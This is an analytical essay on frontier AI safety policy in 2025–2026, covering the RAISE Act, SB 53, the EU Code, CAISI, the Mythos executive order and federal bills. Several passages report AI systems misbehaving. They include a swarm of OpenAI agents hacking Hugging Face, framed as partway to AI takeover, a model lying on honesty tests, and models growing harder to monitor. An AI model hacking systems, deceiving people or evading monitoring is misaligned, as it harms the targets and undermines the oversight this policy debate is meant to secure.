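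Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text copies most of SB 53 but is stricter in a few places (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must describe their safety practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the scheme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine for repeat violations at $3 million. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that the office can also add transparency requirements by regulation, without returning to the legislature.

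The final RAISE Act is stronger than Hochul's draft because the legislature won back some provisions, though not the one that could have stopped a release. One of Lapowsky's sources had seen little difference between signing the draft and vetoing the bill, since the companies already had to do the same things in California, but that judgement is too harsh for the final law.

### Europe's code

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU Code, and the Commission published their final draft in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act that underlies the Code is binding, so a company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

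Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* lists the main duties for such models. Developers must write a safety framework and follow it, assess risks before release, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They need outside evaluators if a model might be riskier than those already on the European market. The code covers risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which has no counterpart in SB 53.

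Safety groups were disappointed with the draft. The Future Society, a think tank, said that "providers got what they wanted", because each company would identify the risks and decide for itself how much risk was unacceptable. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, another think tank, objected that the public would see only summaries of redacted frameworks. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires companies to publish the framework itself, with redactions only for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

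Most frontier companies signed the EU Code of Practice. Mistral, the leading French developer, said early that it would sign, which made it harder for its bigger American rivals to call the rules unworkable. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but left the duties for the most powerful models in place. The Act allows the Commission to fine developers of those models from August 2026.

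Opponents of the Code predicted that it would impose a disproportionate burden. The research group GovAI has since found that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld in the EU 11% of the releases it studied from 2018 to 2026. But the main cause was data protection law rather than the AI Act, according to a summary in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

### A framework that promises nothing

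Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes a framework that covers each required topic in one sentence. In it, the developer promises to "consider" dangerous capabilities and apply whatever safeguards it "judges appropriate". The developer then releases a powerful new model without considering whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework and for failing to publish a risk assessment. Falsely claiming to have done the work would be a further violation. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million. The attorney general would have a much harder time objecting to the framework itself, because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The company could also have replaced even these weak promises, as long as it published the new version and a justification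 within 30 days.

New York's requirement for detail would probably rule out the one-sentence answers, but a long, candid description of lax practices might satisfy it. Under the bill as first passed, the attorney general could have argued that the safeguards were inadequate and asked a court to block the release. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable". That is a weakness, although American courts interpret the word routinely.

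The Commission has the best legal basis for challenging an empty safety framework. The Code gives companies a lot of discretion, but the AI Act separately requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed its plan and still broken the law, though it would have to be willing to challenge the company's technical judgement. The possible fine is also large enough to matter. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. At that rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about 11 minutes, while a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be $1.4 billion.

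Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that fought the moratorium, criticises SB 53 because it sets no minimum standard and requires no outside verification. Both points describe the law accurately. Companies must describe their approach to using third-party evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

xAI has come close to the imaginary developer. Its 2025 framework said that its models should lie no more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 lied 71.9% of the time, and the company released it anyway, as Transformer noted in the week Newsom signed SB 53. The law was not yet in force. The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted in the newsletter *AI #177 Part 1*, says that a later version of the framework dropped both of its numerical limits. xAI may have had other reasons, but once a state can fine companies for breaking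 specific promises, they have a motive to make vaguer ones.

### Will anyone enforce it?

Defenders of SB 53 answer that companies' safety promises were even weaker before the law. Bores says he wrote the RAISE Act because companies failed to keep the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies can now be fined for breaking their commitments. Transformer suggested that published policies may also help people who sue after an accident, by showing judges and juries what the industry regards as reasonable care.

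The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the same documents and disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

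To win such a case, the state would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own document. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

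The second allegation is simpler than the OpenAI dispute because anyone can see whether a company has published a report, without having to interpret a framework. In July 2026 Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with a few benchmark results and no safety information. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so Transformer's Celia Ford wrote that the company may have broken the law: "if this can't trigger enforcement, it's hard to imagine what would". SpaceXAI could still argue that the model falls below the computing threshold, but it seems unlikely that it does, since Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* put it only months behind the leading models.

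In the same week, Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code, released Muse Spark 1.1 with an evaluation report that Transformer called commendably transparent. The law may have encouraged this transparency, though nobody has shown that Meta would have published less without the law.

Outsiders know much less about the confidential parts of the system. Incident reports and assessments of internal models are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that California or New York has the expertise to enforce its law, and note that neither law gives officials a method for analysing the reports they receive.

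### Illinois goes further

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and some have used it as one. Legislators in Michigan and Utah introduced similar bills. In May 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which repeats the transparency rules of California and New York and adds the outside audits that California had removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the American Innovators Network opposed it. Build American AI, the lobbying group tied to Leading the Future, publicly supported it after it had passed.

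Hashim thought this showed that the campaign against federal regulation had backfired. He argued in Transformer that each stronger state law lets safety advocates demand more in exchange for preemption, and he called audits "the new table stakes" for any federal deal. New York's retreat is the best evidence for the fear that SB 53 would become a ceiling, though Illinois is a good counterexample. The companies' endorsements suggest that they don't expect audits to be much of a burden.

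An Illinois auditor would catch the imaginary developer ignoring its framework. But the audits check whether a company follows its own policies, so a company with a nearly empty framework would pass easily. The policy researcher Keller Scholl warned in Transformer that auditors competing for clients will prioritize speed and low cost. Some advocates now want states to accredit auditors, set safety standards and require outside tests of the models. The safety standards would do the most to fix the problem of nearly empty frameworks.

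Dario Amodei defends starting with transparency on the grounds that it will produce the evidence lawmakers need for stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* doubted there was time for this, calling the approach "dangerously naive" given his own forecast that powerful AI was one or two years away. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a light transparency law. Illinois moved faster, adding audits about nine months later, but no state has yet returned to the ban on dangerous releases that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

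## Did the movement or the models change federal policy?

While states were writing laws, the federal government evaluated frontier models mainly through a small Commerce Department office that the Biden administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute. Congress had never written the office into law, so a new administration could change it at will. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

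### Losing the word "safety"

Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that the institute's mission changed along with its name. Its old aim was to advance "the science of AI safety", and its new one is to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

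Much of the testing survived. CAISI stayed inside NIST, the government's standards agency, and became industry's main contact for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. The United States also stayed in the international network of similar institutes, which dropped "safety" from its own name.

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* briefly covered the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer expected CAISI to do "much of the same work", with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but cited the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that the announcement left out loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation was content with the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under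 a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

Although the administration openly scorned AI safety, it renamed an office that could test models for dangerous abilities and kept it open. That was better than closing it, but the office's stated priorities no longer included the danger that worries the movement most.

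CAISI has become less independent since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's head became acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. By November, the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI is tiny, still has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

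CAISI still works with industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale released a benchmark, made with CAISI, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The title uses "CAISSI" because the center has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though Transformer still calls it CAISI.

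### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access further.

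Hashim thought some government control was justified, but objected in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House had no legal authority to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to try. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Officials drafted an executive order to give the arrangement a firmer basis, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to him between the previous evening and that morning. He called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. One person familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

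Transformer reported that Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross revived the order. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony.

### What the order does

Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with officials to select those partners. The scheme doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

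One could easily argue that the order wasn't a victory for the safety movement. Companies can decline to take part, and the order doesn't specify what happens if a model is too dangerous. The May draft had allowed 90 days of access. Politico called the cut to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A reader commenting on Hashim's article thought the order read like "a guarantee against preflight checks" and believed the clause against licensing was a late concession. However, the clause was also in the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

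Yet some opponents of regulation thought they had lost. Ball called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration and a mistake, because he saw it as a step toward licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a similar point more approvingly, arguing that the order rules out a mandatory regime but creates what such a regime would most need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

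Ten days later the administration used export controls, rather than the order, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. That was a much stricter constraint than anything in the order, but the government imposed it without due process, using powers designed for other things, so it is hard to count as a win for people who had asked for clear rules.

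### Did Mythos make regulation inevitable?

Hashim argues that the order was "inevitable". Safety advocates had long predicted that AI models would become powerful enough to threaten national security and that governments would then have to regulate them. In his telling, their loudest opponents denied that models would ever get that far, a position they could no longer defend once Mythos did. "You can't not regulate AI," he wrote in Transformer, because capable models turn even committed opponents into "begrudging regulators".

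The timing supports his view that the models caused the change. Advocates had spent more than a year getting almost nowhere with this White House, and its behaviour changed within weeks of Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) gave the same explanation before Trump signed anything.

But Hashim moves too quickly from a national security response to regulation. A government that discovers a powerful hacking tool may want to use it as well as test it. In the week of the signing, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that safety "isn't the centerpiece" of the policy, which was mainly about cybersecurity and national security. "Inevitable" is also a strong word for an order that fell apart after a few conversations and came back only because three senior officials fought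 for it. Mythos probably made some federal response very likely, but it didn't determine which one.

If the model was the main cause, the movement can claim credit for an accurate forecast but not much for its lobbying. The forecast was also only partly confirmed, since Mythos's hacking ability is not evidence that humans will lose control of such systems. The order does little to address that larger fear. Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

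Advocates can reply that they had spent years preparing ideas and institutions for this moment. The evidence for this is mixed. Advocates had been promoting the order's basic design, in which a dangerous capability triggers extra scrutiny before release, and leading developers were already used to voluntary tests through CAISI. But Hashim complained in the spring that researchers had proposed "countless frameworks" and that the White House was still "playing it by ear". The order officials eventually wrote puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover and doesn't mention CAISI.

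The reply works better for Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos had motivated her to back a federal AI bill, but Bullock notes that some of the bill's transparency rules come almost word for word from SB 53, which safety groups had sponsored.

Anthropic's role makes it even harder to separate the movement's influence from that of the models. Many people from the movement work there, and the company chose to restrict Mythos and publicise the danger. A less worried developer might have released a similar model with little warning, and officials might have learned what it could do from an attack. In that sense, the movement helped make the model's capabilities a political issue. But it also helped build those capabilities, which Anthropic's critics probably wouldn't count as a policy success.

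### From "conspiracy" to accord

The summer of 2026 was a good test of the idea that frightening models force politicians to act. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and members of Congress called for hearings. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found that nobody was organising any hearings. One staffer said the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was in recess, the House was about to leave for the midterm campaign, and both had a budget and a war with Iran to deal with.

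In September, the companies' own leaders called for a slowdown and federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". JD Vance said something similar, Hashim and colleagues reported: "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop."

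In June, Hashim expected Republicans to support Trump's new policy, but warned that Trump was capricious and might change his mind. The warning proved more accurate than the prediction. By September, Hashim was accusing Trump of "doing exactly nothing". That was too harsh given the June order, but it fairly described Trump's response to the companies' request for a law.

Trump's position then shifted again. On the day of the September safety accord, he also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton,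 the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord set no deadlines, but in early December the task force agreed on some with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any of its models had been examined.

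Lobbying may deserve more credit for the accord than for the June order. No single model set off the accord the way Mythos set off the order. The accord followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, a run of alarming polls and public pleas from the companies' own leaders. But all these people could point to the rogue agents, and the companies had asked for legislation, not an accord.

### The bills in Congress

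The first serious federal bill of the year was the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published as a discussion draft in June. It would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year. Developers would have to hire CAISI-licensed auditors, who would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own policy. That would catch a company with an empty safety framework, which an Illinois audit would not. The draft didn't clearly force companies to act on the auditors' findings, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would.

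In exchange, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Its sponsors presented this as a narrow clause about frontier safety, but Bullock doubted that courts would read it that way. In similar cases, judges have considered a state law's practical effect. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock was more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass during those three years. He called the federal half of the draft the best framework yet proposed, but thought the whole would do more harm than good.

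Hashim also thought it was the best AI safety bill yet, but didn't expect it to get far. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety groups opposed it, House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

By December, the proposals had become much more favorable to the movement. Hashim and colleagues compare three newer ones, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do. It would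 also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming of CAISI, June 2025 | Executive action | Nothing new; testing is voluntary |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Executive action | Voluntary early access, for cyber risks only |
| Export controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | Executive action under existing powers | Binding on one company |
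| Accord and Super Intelligence Force deadlines | Voluntary pledges to the executive | Auditors, safety teams and internal standards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Would require transparency and audits; would block some state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would require government testing and safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Would require a licence before release |
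| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would set up outside evaluations, without binding standards |

None of these is a law passed by Congress. Trump or a successor could withdraw the June order as quickly as Trump withdrew Biden's. Celeste Maloy of Utah, a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, is the only Republican behind any of the three newer proposals.

### Has any of it slowed the race?

Some people in the movement think counting policy wins misses the point. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the AI safety community has passed a "point of no return", after which catastrophe is likely and out of its control. The author helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop scaling up their models if tests reveal dangers they can't handle. Those promises were central to the plan the author describes from 2024,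 in which they would give researchers time to use moderately powerful AI to help work out how to make stronger systems safe.

Two years later the author thought the promises were unlikely to hold. Most companies had written weaker policies than the proposal envisaged, Anthropic had loosened its policy, and xAI had plausibly already broken its own. AI was also improving fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility. The author worried that the movement had staked too much on Anthropic, which by the author's estimate employed most of the movement's talent. The Trump administration's hostility was, in the author's view, another setback.

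Federal policy in 2026 seems to do little to buy time. The June order might delay a release by a month, but companies can keep training in the meantime, and the December pledges don't limit how capable a model may be. Of the three newer proposals, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development, and most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim called "a very, very long wait".

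*Have we already lost?* still answers no, for political and technical reasons. Hardly anyone in AI companies or government wants to die, and the American public distrusts the industry. Government testing institutes had survived, and people found concrete dangers such as Mythos easier to take seriously than abstract arguments. Europe might also be readier to oppose Washington than it once was. On the technical side, improvised safety methods had worked on stronger models than some people expected, and researchers could still learn a lot from models' written reasoning. The author considered it most important that AI systems had not begun pursuing coherent goals of their own or deliberately sabotaging the companies that built them.

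The political reasons given in April have mostly held up. Mythos got a response from a hostile White House, public worry became harder for politicians to ignore, and CAISI survived, though with less independence. The technical reasons have held up poorly. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was much harder to monitor than its earlier models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover through the AI company itself.
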